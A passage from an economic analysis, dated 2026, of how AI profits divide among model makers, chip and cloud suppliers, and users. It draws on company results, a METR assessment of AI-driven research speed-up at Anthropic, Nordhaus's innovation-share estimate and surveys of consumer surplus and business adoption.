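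| 15% and 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% and 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10% and 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion | $733 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace of $68 billion a year is well above Peterson's starting figure, but doubling both companies' starting revenue lowers the requirement by only 2% or 3%, because most of the value lies far in the future. Anthropic would still have to grow between 6 and 22 times from $68 billion. Its third-quarter operating margin of −3% is also better than Peterson's opening −10%, but nine months of accounts are not enough to tell whether it will reach 25% or 40% and stay there.

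In Peterson's example, OpenAI has 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats, up from just over 50 million and 9 million in February 2026. These would bring in only $52.8 billion a year, which is 15% of what OpenAI needs in the most lenient case and 4% in the strictest. Nearly all the rest would have to come from customers who pay by the token. These customers can switch most easily, and open models limit what a maker can charge them.

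Peterson concludes that access alone could be enough, but only under demanding conditions. If customers around the world spent $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, OpenAI and Anthropic would need between 15% and 56% of it. He also tested the higher valuations that investors were discussing in the autumn, $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic. At those valuations, the strict requirement rises to $5.37 trillion, more than the entire market he assumed.

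Anthropic's prospectus implies a far bigger market of about $40 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. This is the estimated value of all the knowledge work done in the world in 2025, so $2.79 trillion would be 7% of it. But the $40 trillion measures value created, and the makers may keep only a small part of that.

Peterson reviews the public evidence that the makers are looking for income beyond selling access to their models. OpenAI has proposed charging for results and licensing discoveries. In a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo, GPT-5 proposed experiments, a robotic laboratory ran them, and the cost of producing a protein fell by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, but nobody has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share. Consulting wouldn't bring in enough either. Accenture, one of the largest consulting firms,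 generated $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what each company needs in the strict case.

The exercise shows that the prices are justified only if the makers keep wide margins for decades. If the years after the tenth counted for only half as much, the revenue required in year ten would rise by about 63%. This doesn't prove that the valuations are wrong. Peterson can't observe what investors expect, and the headline prices probably overstate what the companies are worth, since the newest investors get protections that other shareholders lack.

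### How a lead could pay for itself

Margins could last that long if being ahead made it easier to stay ahead. Three mechanisms might have this effect, and the accounts provide more evidence about some than others.

Makers might learn how to improve a model from the way customers use it. The accounts contain no figure for this, and corporate contracts usually bar makers from training on customers' data. The closest statistic is Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900%, reported by Financial Express (2026), meaning that customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900. That growth could equally come from better models or from agents that use more tokens. OpenAI's experience also counts somewhat against the idea, since it has well over a billion weekly users, yet its models are roughly level with Anthropic's. Perhaps makers learn less from conversations with the public than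 from long coding jobs.

A maker's own products might tie customers to its models, and the accounts offer some support for this. Among customers who spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, more than half were using both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its applications in the third quarter, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. A firm that has built its software on Claude and also given its programmers Claude Code would have to replace both if it left.

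But customers are free to leave. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers, and the company warned that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract and could cut their spending, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). No competitor has yet had a clearly better model for long enough to show whether the products would keep their customers.

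AI that speeds up AI research is the mechanism with the most at stake. A maker with the best model could use it to build the next one sooner and pull further ahead. The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

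The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that researchers found the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no major bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they tentatively put AI's share of the current speed-up at 80%.

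This could widen a lead. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year. If a leader improved at 1.9 times that rate while a rival 8 points behind continued at the old rate, the gap would be about 21 points after a year, and a rival that had caught up before could not expect to do so again.

The estimate is uncertain, however. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. At 1.4, the gap in the example would reach only about 14 points. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

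In informal polls, employees using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but if the answers are even roughly right, large individual gains are producing only a modest increase in the speed of research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

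In the METR case, most of the speed-up comes from unreleased models, which competitors can't buy. This is the best argument that Anthropic will keep the gain. But McCandlish defended the redactions partly because the details might give others a roadmap to go faster. If a description is enough to help a rival, some of the advantage is knowledge, which spreads when people change jobs or publish papers. METR examined only Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Google is speeding up just as much. If they are, faster research will improve models without lengthening any one company's lead.

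### Paying to stay ahead

EMI lost the market for its CT scanner once larger companies could make one as good. Anthropic avoids this by replacing its product before others have copied it, and it has to pay for each replacement.

Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month after the costs of serving and selling it. It pays for itself in six months. But if a competitor matches it after four months and forces the price down so far that it earns only $100 million a month, recovering the remaining $1 billion takes another ten months. A maker that releases a successor every two or three months will have replaced the model long before then, so the successor's earnings will have to cover the rest of its cost.

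On this view, the 36 cents of each dollar of revenue that Anthropic spends on computing for research is closer to a running cost, like rent, than to an investment it can finish making. The 85 cents left after serving customers therefore overstates what the company could keep even in a good year. Optimists reply that the share spent on research computing is shrinking, since it was 103 cents of each dollar a year earlier. The accounts support them so far, but they cover a year in which revenue grew fourteenfold. If sales grow more slowly than the cost of training, the share will rise again.

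Anthropic has never tried spending less on research, so the accounts can't show what would happen if it did. The third quarter is the closest thing to a test. thezvi attributes the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practice than its competitors'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Other possible causes include a summer lull in business spending and a shortage of chips, and one quarter isn't enough to separate them. But if Anthropic could keep its lead without continued research spending, it shouldn't have lost momentum so quickly.

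Anthropic doesn't seem to regard its position as secure. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, and thezvi expects the release to lift sales strongly in the fourth quarter. A recovery would be another sign that customers follow whichever model is best at the moment, which is why model makers have to keep spending.

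## What chipmakers and cloud companies keep

Anthropic's largest expense is computing, and the cloud companies that supply that computing spend much of their money on chips. These suppliers have so far been much more profitable than the model makers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic lost 3 cents on each dollar of revenue. Over almost the same three months, Nvidia made an operating profit of 67 cents on each dollar of revenue.

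### Scarcity rent

Part of a chipmaker's profit comes from having a better product. Another part can be scarcity rent, the profit a supplier earns because nobody can quickly produce more of something buyers need.

Suppose memory makers can produce a million units a month at $20 each, including a normal return on their factories. Demand then jumps to two million units at that price. A new factory takes three years to build, so the price rises until buyers want only a million again, say at $100. The makers now keep an extra $80 on every unit, although neither their product nor their costs have changed. This extra income, called scarcity rent, lasts until enough new factories open. A monopolist might also charge $100, but it would do so by holding back output, whereas scarcity rent can arise when every factory is running at full capacity.

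The maker doesn't always get the rent. If it had promised its regular customers a price of $30, it would keep only $10 a unit, and each unit would be worth $70 more than those customers paid for it. Economists call the $100 the shadow price, the value of one more unit to a buyer who can't get one.

### The results for autumn 2026

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone can use it. Nvidia designs the processor, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures it. Memory makers such as South Korea's SK hynix supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Cloud companies then buy the finished machines and rent them out.

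The table below uses results published by Nvidia, SK hynix (2026) and Microsoft (*FY27 Q1*). The TSMC figures come from The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026), and the Google Cloud figures come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) gives the dollar value of SK hynix's profit.

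| Company | Quarterly revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chip design) | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% | 63% |
| SK hynix (memory) | about $79 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% | 47% |
| TSMC (chip manufacture) | $46.7 billion | $27.4 billion | 59% | 51% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion | 36% | 24% |
| Microsoft (whole company) | $92.3 billion | $45.9 billion | 50% | 49% |

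Nvidia, SK hynix and TSMC together made about $168 billion in profit in one quarter. Adding their revenues instead would count some money twice, because TSMC's sales are among Nvidia's costs. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion, so their customers can't have paid for most of the chipmakers' profit. Much of the money comes from cloud and internet companies that are building data centres ahead of the sales they expect.

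SK hynix comes closest to the textbook case of scarcity rent. Its revenue more than quadrupled in a year while its costs rose by 63%, so about 90% of the added revenue was profit. According to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026), the company's prices rose in a single quarter by a high-20s percentage for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and by a mid-20s percentage for NAND, which stores files. Total revenue grew by 32% that quarter, so most of the growth came from higher prices rather than from selling more memory.

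Nvidia's profits followed a different pattern, growing because it sold more at a markup that was already very high. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the latest quarter, up from 73.4% a year earlier, although revenue had doubled. That looks more like a reward for its designs, and for the software other people have written to run on them, than the result of a sudden shortage.

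### Which profits come from AI

Nvidia's figures are the easiest to attribute to AI. Its data centre business brought in $107.6 billion, 93% of its revenue, and most of that came from AI. TSMC reports that high-performance computing provided 68% of its revenue, but this category is broader than AI, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC doesn't publish the profit it makes on AI chips.

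Nobody can cleanly separate SK hynix's AI profit from the rest. Factories that make memory for AI can't make as much for laptops and phones, so a shortage that starts in data centres also raises the price of ordinary memory. Laptop buyers who never use AI may therefore be paying part of the rent it created.

The cloud figures include much besides AI. Google Cloud includes office software and conventional computing, and Microsoft Cloud's revenue of $63.9 billion includes subscriptions to Microsoft's office software. Azure, the part of Microsoft Cloud that rents out computing, had revenue of $33.2 billion, up 48% in a year, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Microsoft's results give no operating profit for Azure or for AI.

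Cloud companies' profit margins also look better than their cash flow. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Alphabet spreads that cost in its accounts over the years it uses them. If they last six years on average, one quarter's spending adds about $2.1 billion to the costs of every later quarter in that period, and a year of spending at the same rate adds $8.6 billion. That is more than three-quarters of Google Cloud's current quarterly operating profit, though some of the equipment serves Google's search engine and other products. Google Cloud has to keep growing quickly to maintain its margin.

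### The bottleneck upstream

Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that model makers can hold on to their customers, but their second thesis is that the suppliers can. They cite estimates that AI chips took 9% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre generation of manufacturing technology in 2025 and would take 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers, and a new entrant couldn't get similar ones in a reasonable time. Switching chip factories is also harder than switching models, which a customer can do by changing a setting.

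Garicano and Saa-Requejo also ask why TSMC and Nvidia, when they can't meet demand, ration their output among customers instead of raising prices until demand falls to match supply. They think the companies are giving up some profit now to help the market grow. They conclude that the rents go to TSMC, Nvidia and the three main memory makers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron.

When computing is rationed, chipmakers and cloud companies don't keep all of the scarcity rent, because customers that signed contracts early, including model makers, get part of it. Anthropic had to pay significantly more for computing under short-term deals than under multi-year ones, which suggests that its older contracts were worth more than they cost.

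Rents also move between suppliers. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% next quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its components now cost more, and it is honouring orders it accepted at the old prices. On forecast quarterly revenue of $130 billion, the drop is worth roughly $4 billion, much of which probably goes to the memory makers. Nvidia plans to raise its prices next year, which would pass the cost on to cloud companies.

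The OECD attributes the concentration in chips to high fixed costs, long development times and supply that barely grows when prices rise. In cloud computing, three companies had 74% of the world market in 2023. The OECD also calls the market for models highly oligopolistic, because entry is so expensive, but finds the lead there highly contested. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and those offering the best performance for the price usually keep that position for only a few months. The OECD cautions that concentration doesn't prove a lack of competition, and its market shares for chips and cloud date from before most of the boom.

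*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, covers the 20 largest AI companies. The top seven, all American and publicly traded, were worth more than twice as much as the other 13 combined. But the valuations cover whole companies, including Apple and Tesla, which earn most of their money from phones and cars. The more useful finding is that the American giants now operate in three or four of the industry's five layers on average, up from two in the early 2000s. TSMC, SK hynix and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, have stayed specialised.

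### Why open models can help hardware companies

Open models need chips to run, so chipmakers have less reason to fear them than companies that sell access to closed models do. Hargreaves Lansdown's note *TSMC (Q3 Results)* lists cheaper open models among the sources of extra demand for TSMC, and the broker expects TSMC to do well whoever provides the AI.

How much open models help chipmakers and cloud companies depends on why the models are cheaper. If a new model needs half the computing for each job, customers have to run twice as many jobs to keep the chips as busy as before. If it needs the same computing and is cheaper only because no model maker adds a markup, any extra use increases demand for chips.

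The markup also pays for chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 51 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, 15 cents to serve customers and 36 cents for research. If a customer moves a $1 job to an open model that needs the same 15 cents of computing and costs 20 cents from a host, spending on computing falls from 51 cents to 15, unless use grows to about 3.4 times its previous level. With a price cut of 80%, that growth requires an elasticity of about 0.76, just below the estimates of 0.78 and 1.11 from OpenRouter. Those estimates come from much smaller price differences, so total spending on computing could rise or fall. The example assumes that Anthropic would cut its research in line with its lost sales, and that the open model's developer spends nothing on training. Both assumptions probably make the outcome look worse for hardware companies than it would be.

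The release of DeepSeek R1 tested whether a cheaper, open model would reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, but its revenue rose from $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before to $44.1 billion in the next quarter, $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025 and $115.8 billion a year later. The first increase is weak evidence, because customers had ordered many of those chips before R1 came out. But customers then had almost two years to reduce their orders, and their quarterly spending roughly tripled.

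This is good evidence that cheaper models didn't reduce total demand for computing. It is weaker evidence that open models increased demand, because AI agents spread in the same period and the makers of closed models were also buying heavily. Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud and internet companies rose by 71% in the year to October 2026, while sales to smaller clouds, industrial firms and other businesses rose by 195%. The second group includes many hosts of open models, but also specialist clouds such as CoreWeave that rent computing to OpenAI.

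Open models also make it easier to do without a particular chipmaker, because anyone with the weights can adapt the model to another company's chips. A Chinese firm that runs DeepSeek on Chinese chips adds to the world's demand for computing but not to Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data centre computing revenue from China.

### Companies that own part of the model makers

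Profits are hard to sort by layer because some companies work in more than one. Alphabet works in several layers through Google, and it owns part of Anthropic. Amazon designs chips, runs the largest cloud business and owns part of Anthropic. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. Frost and colleagues found that the American giants accounted for nearly 70% of AI companies' deals in model developers in the early 2020s.

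Alphabet gets a share of the profit whether or not model makers keep their margins, because it owns Anthropic shares and sells computing. If a bank moves its work from Claude to an open model hosted on Google Cloud, Alphabet may lose a little on its shares but still sells the computing, possibly on its own chips. If the bank moves back, Alphabet gains as a shareholder and may still supply the computing.

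These stakes also distort reported profits. Alphabet reported a net profit of $200.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $357.3 billion. Only $26.2 billion of the profit came in the third quarter. Its operating margin that quarter was 32%, and at that rate the first half's revenue of about $230 billion would have produced roughly $73 billion before tax. At least $100 billion of the first-half profit must have come from outside its operations, presumably largely from increases in the value of its shareholdings.

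In the third quarter Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on shares. ABC Color, citing CNBC, attributes the loss to SpaceX and Anthropic, while TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) names only SpaceX. Alphabet's operating profit is a better measure of what it keeps from selling computing than its gains or losses on shares.

Microsoft's net income rose 32% in a year, but only 18% excluding the effect of its OpenAI investment. That investment reduced its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion in 2025 and added $0.2 billion in 2026, although OpenAI was still losing more than $10 billion a quarter.

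Operating profit can also overstate what a supplier keeps when it finances its own customer. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure. If Anthropic spends Microsoft's $5 billion on Azure, Microsoft records $5 billion of revenue but no expense for the investment, because it received shares in return. Microsoft has really gained only if those shares turn out to be worth what it paid.

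### What could end the rents

New factories usually end the high profits that come from a shortage. TSMC has around 25 under way, according to Hargreaves Lansdown, and SK hynix plans to invest much more in 2027. SK hynix still expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. It benefits in contract negotiations if customers believe this forecast, but fourteen large customers have already signed agreements, typically for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that all of the company's announced capacity is reserved until 2029, so some of those reservations must be looser than a long-term agreement.

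The agreements let prices move with the market within an agreed range, which protects SK hynix if prices fall sharply and its customers if they rise sharply. Memory makers have good reason to want that protection. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, and three years later it made a profit more than ten times that size in one quarter.

In-house chips threaten Nvidia more than the rest of the supply chain. A cloud company that designs its own chip avoids Nvidia's gross margin of 75 cents on the dollar, but it has to pay for the design and still needs a manufacturer and memory. Only the largest buyers can spread the design cost over enough chips. The main examples are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Google now sells TPU systems to other companies, and Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) lists those sales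 among the reasons for Google Cloud's growth. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against such chips, Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, largely sidestepped the question. The big cloud companies still bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products in the quarter, so their own chips haven't yet replaced Nvidia's on a large scale.

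More efficient models could end the shortage if the computing needed per task fell faster than use grew. That didn't happen after R1, but many people were adopting AI for the first time during the growth that followed.

The greatest danger is that demand grows but falls short of what companies have already promised to buy. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and $203 billion of that is due in its next financial year. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of credit for a data centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Alphabet's commitments come to $1.08 trillion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), and Anthropic's to about $895 billion. Some of these promises depend on each other, since Anthropic's payments are income for the cloud companies that order the chips.

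Cloud companies' cash flow already shows the strain. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during the quarter, issued $28.7 billion of debt and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, partly because suppliers delivered some capacity late. Kim Woo-hyun, SK hynix's finance chief, acknowledged that large technology companies were looking more closely at the returns on their projects and the timing of their investments.

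### The fibre boom

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. That was still extremely fast, but many companies had built for the higher figure at the same time. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light through one strand of glass, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground.

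Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12.4 billion. WorldCom followed in July, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Among the suppliers, Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold inventory in 2001, and Lucent had lent money to customers who then couldn't pay for its equipment. In 2003 a Singaporean company took control of Global Crossing for $250 million. New owners could sell capacity for far less than it had cost to build, and cheap bandwidth helped make services such as online video affordable.

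The companies that built the internet's infrastructure lost money even though traffic kept growing, so rapid growth in AI use doesn't guarantee that chipmakers and cloud companies will keep their current profits. Nvidia's guarantees and purchase commitments also expose it to the kind of losses that hurt Lucent and Cisco.

Much of the fibre lay unused for years, whereas customers are waiting for AI chips and use them as soon as they arrive. Alphabet and Microsoft also have large profits from other businesses, which Global Crossing never had. If a collapse did come, users might gain less than they did from fibre, which stayed useful for decades. A chip loses much of its value within several years, so whoever bought the machines cheaply would have less time to use them. The buildings and their power connections would last longer than the chips.

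## What the firms and people who use AI keep

The people and firms that use AI may gain more than its suppliers, as happened with fibre-optic cable. Their gains are harder to find because most never show up as anyone's profit.

### How competition passes savings on

Suppose ten accounting firms each charge $100 to prepare a tax return and spend $80 on staff and other costs. One firm starts using an AI model that costs $2 per return and saves $32 of staff time, so its profit per return rises from $20 to $50. The other nine can buy the same model, and once they have, any firm can win customers by cutting its price to $95, then $90. When the price reaches $70, every firm again makes $20 per return, and taxpayers save $30.

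All of these firms would then truthfully report in a survey that AI had not raised their profits. But none of them could stop using the model, because a firm with the old costs would lose $10 on every return.

Small businesses both save money and lose sales because of AI. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, frequent users estimated that AI saved them the equivalent of 16% of their revenue by replacing outside help they had paid for. They also estimated losing 7% of revenue to customers who used AI instead of buying their services. These are owners' rough guesses, but they show that one small firm's savings can reduce another's sales.

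### Nordhaus's 2.2%

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that inventors had kept about 2.2% of the gains from new technology in American business outside farming since the Second World War, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004).

A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep its price and earn more, or cut its price. If inventors kept most of the gains, profits would rise with productivity and prices would fall relatively little. Nordhaus modeled this choice and estimated that inventors keep 7% of the gain in the first year. Imitation, expiring patents and better products then reduce that share by a fifth each year.

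Suppose an invention is worth $100 a year to society indefinitely. The inventor keeps $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that. At a discount rate of 9% a year, the inventor's income is worth about $26 today and society's whole gain about $1,211, so the inventor keeps 2.2% of it.

AI companies may start with much more than 7% and lose their share faster. By the same calculation, a company that kept 30% of the gain in the first year and lost half of its share every year after that would end up with under 5% of the total gain.

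Nordhaus's figure is an average over very different industries. Drug companies with strong patents can keep a large part of the gain, but nobody can own public knowledge such as that used in weather forecasting. The figure also counts only profit above the normal return on investment. A cloud company that earns an ordinary return on $500 billion of data centres makes a great deal of money, none of which is in the 2.2%. The estimate is therefore a reason to doubt that model makers will earn exceptional profits for long, but it can't be used to predict how large the industry will be.

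Nordhaus used his estimates of the share of gains that innovators keep to look back at the dot-com boom, when the shares of computer, software and telecom companies rose by about $6 trillion. That rise would have been justified if the companies could keep about 90% of the gains from their innovations. At the rates he estimated, the innovations were worth only about $400 billion to them.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

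Gross domestic product counts what people pay for, so a free chatbot that helps someone write a job application adds almost nothing to it. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure this missing value and estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google made roughly $7 billion from it in the United States. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the estimate from their Wall Street Journal article.

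Surveys of this kind offer people money to go without something. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked each respondent whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each sum forms a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access.

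Collis's slides, published by Ivey Business School, show one such curve. About 56% of users refused $1 to give up chatbots for a month, 42% refused $20, 28% refused $55 and 12% refused $400. The average was $98 a month, or $97 billion a year across 82.3 million users. Most users valued chatbots far below the average. Joining the points with straight lines attributes about $92 of the $98 to the 28% who refused $55.

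| Period | US users | Average value per month | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 82 million | $98 | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | 99 million | $98 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 115 million | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | no figure | slightly lower than in March | $183 billion |

The July 2026 figures come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the estimates. If the value per user fell, the number of users must have passed 122 million.

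The 2024 total is probably too high. It uses an average value of $98 per user, which is also the average for July 2025, so Collis and Brynjolfsson seem to have multiplied 2024's users by a value measured in 2025. The median value per user was only $0.52 in a small survey in December 2024 and had risen to $3.39 by July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their 2026 estimate with $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue, which comes from a July 2025 forecast, and spending has grown since. Even if American consumers now paid $30 billion a year, they would still keep about 86% of the combined total of consumer benefit and revenue.

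All these figures rest on hypothetical answers from people who take online surveys. People also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, which may make the figures too high. But 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation understates their value by capping it there. Some of the value may come from competition between users. An office worker might want $500 to give up chatbots while her colleagues kept theirs, and much less if everyone gave them up together. Adding up such answers would overstate what the country gains.

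The survey asked about giving up every chatbot at once, so it measures the value of AI access and provides little direct evidence about the frontier premium. Its results suggest that the premium is small for the typical consumer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued access. With other characteristics held equal, paid subscribers valued access at only about $2.90 a month more than people without a paid subscription. That amount is in addition to the subscription fee, which they would save by giving up access.

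### Wide use and little profit

According to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 25.0% of American workplaces were using AI at the start of December 2026, and another 28.2% expected to be using it within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, the share using it was above 60%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the overall share at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, so use has grown quickly since the spring. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the bureau broadened its question that month.

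Other surveys find far higher use because they count different things. At the end of 2025, about 18% of firms and about 41% of workers were using AI, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The 18% figure counts a corner shop and a hospital chain as one firm each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a paper by Census researchers, weighted firms by their number of employees and found that the share rose to 32%. It also found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer parts of the business.

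Nearly nine in ten respondents to a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption surges, but companies still struggle* (2026). Yet only 37% reported any positive effect on operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Among the individuals who answered, 80% said AI had made them more productive.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a survey of nearly 750 executives, mostly finance chiefs, by the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve Banks and Duke University. On average, the executives thought AI had raised their firms' output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. The changes in revenue and staff numbers that they attributed to AI implied a much smaller gain, about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing,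 construction and low-skill services.

Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is probably lagging behind real improvements. Price competition would produce the same pattern. If AI helps a firm's staff produce 1.8% more and competition pushes its prices down by 1%, its revenue per worker rises by only 0.8%, and its customers get the rest. Executives may also overrate a technology they have just paid for. The survey can't tell these explanations apart, and only some of them involve a gain to anyone.

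A survey of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found smaller effects. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 89% of executives surveyed had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The survey ended in January 2026, before the models and agents that drove this year's growth in spending.

### Organisation or model quality

Garicano and Saa-Requejo explain the missing profits differently. Their third thesis is that intelligence is not the bottleneck in most organisations. Firms have not redesigned their work, and they lack the authority to change it, data of their own and a way to overcome internal resistance. Replacing a six-month-old model with today's best does little about any of these problems.

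One of their examples is a tax authority that wants AI to find suspected fraud. A model can compare declarations and flag odd ones, but the authority must justify every adverse decision in law, and the taxpayer can appeal. Suppose its officers can process 200 cases a month, and 60% of the cases the current model flags are fraud. They will find 120 frauds a month. With a better model that is right 70% of the time, they would find 140, however many files the model reads. If the authority simplified its procedure so that officers could process 400 cases a month, they would find 240 with the old model.

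Their other example is American hospitals. From 2009 the US government spent $27 billion to replace paper records with digital ones. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day on the records and a quarter with patients.

Some organisational limits last only until a model can do the work that causes the delay, and this is partly true of both examples. Doctors spend so long on digital records partly because somebody has to type the notes. A model that wrote accurate notes by listening to the consultation would free some of that time with little reorganisation. A model that could draft a sound legal justification would speed up the tax officers too.

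Among executives whose firms had not invested in AI by the end of 2025, 42% told Baslandze and colleagues that the technology was too immature, and 36% said their staff weren't trained to use it. That is evidence against the thesis, at least for those firms. McKinsey's results are evidence for it, because models improved greatly between its 2025 and 2026 surveys while the share of organisations seeing any effect on profit stayed at about 37%. But the question McKinsey asked doesn't measure whether gains grew at firms that were already benefiting.

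McKinsey's best evidence for reorganisation concerns the 6% of respondents it calls high performers, who attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with about a quarter of the others. Those figures imply that about 16% of the organisations that redesigned their work were high performers, compared with about 2% of those that didn't. Redesign is therefore associated with success, but most organisations that tried it were not high performers. Firms where AI already worked well may also have been readier to reorganise around it. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganising companies, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

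Coding is the hardest case for the thesis. Programmers pay for the best models, as Anthropic's sales show. Automated tests can check much of the work, and a programmer can start using a better model without a new procedure or legal approval. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that about a fifth of organisations were using coding agents on a large scale, and that nearly a third had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves. If such a firm saves a $200,000 annual licence and spends $80,000 on model use and programmers' time, it keeps $120,000 and the software company loses a $200,000 sale.

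Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that coding may be an exception, but say coding is a small part of the economy. This understates its importance if agents start doing other office work the same way, by running software and checking the results. Even in coding, individuals' gains don't fully become gains for the organisation, as the much smaller speed-up in Anthropic's research suggests.

The thesis seems to hold for work that has to pass through approvals, appeals or other people's schedules, but not for work that software can check. A firm with both kinds of work gets more from the frontier model in its engineering department than in its legal department.

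### A few heavy adopters

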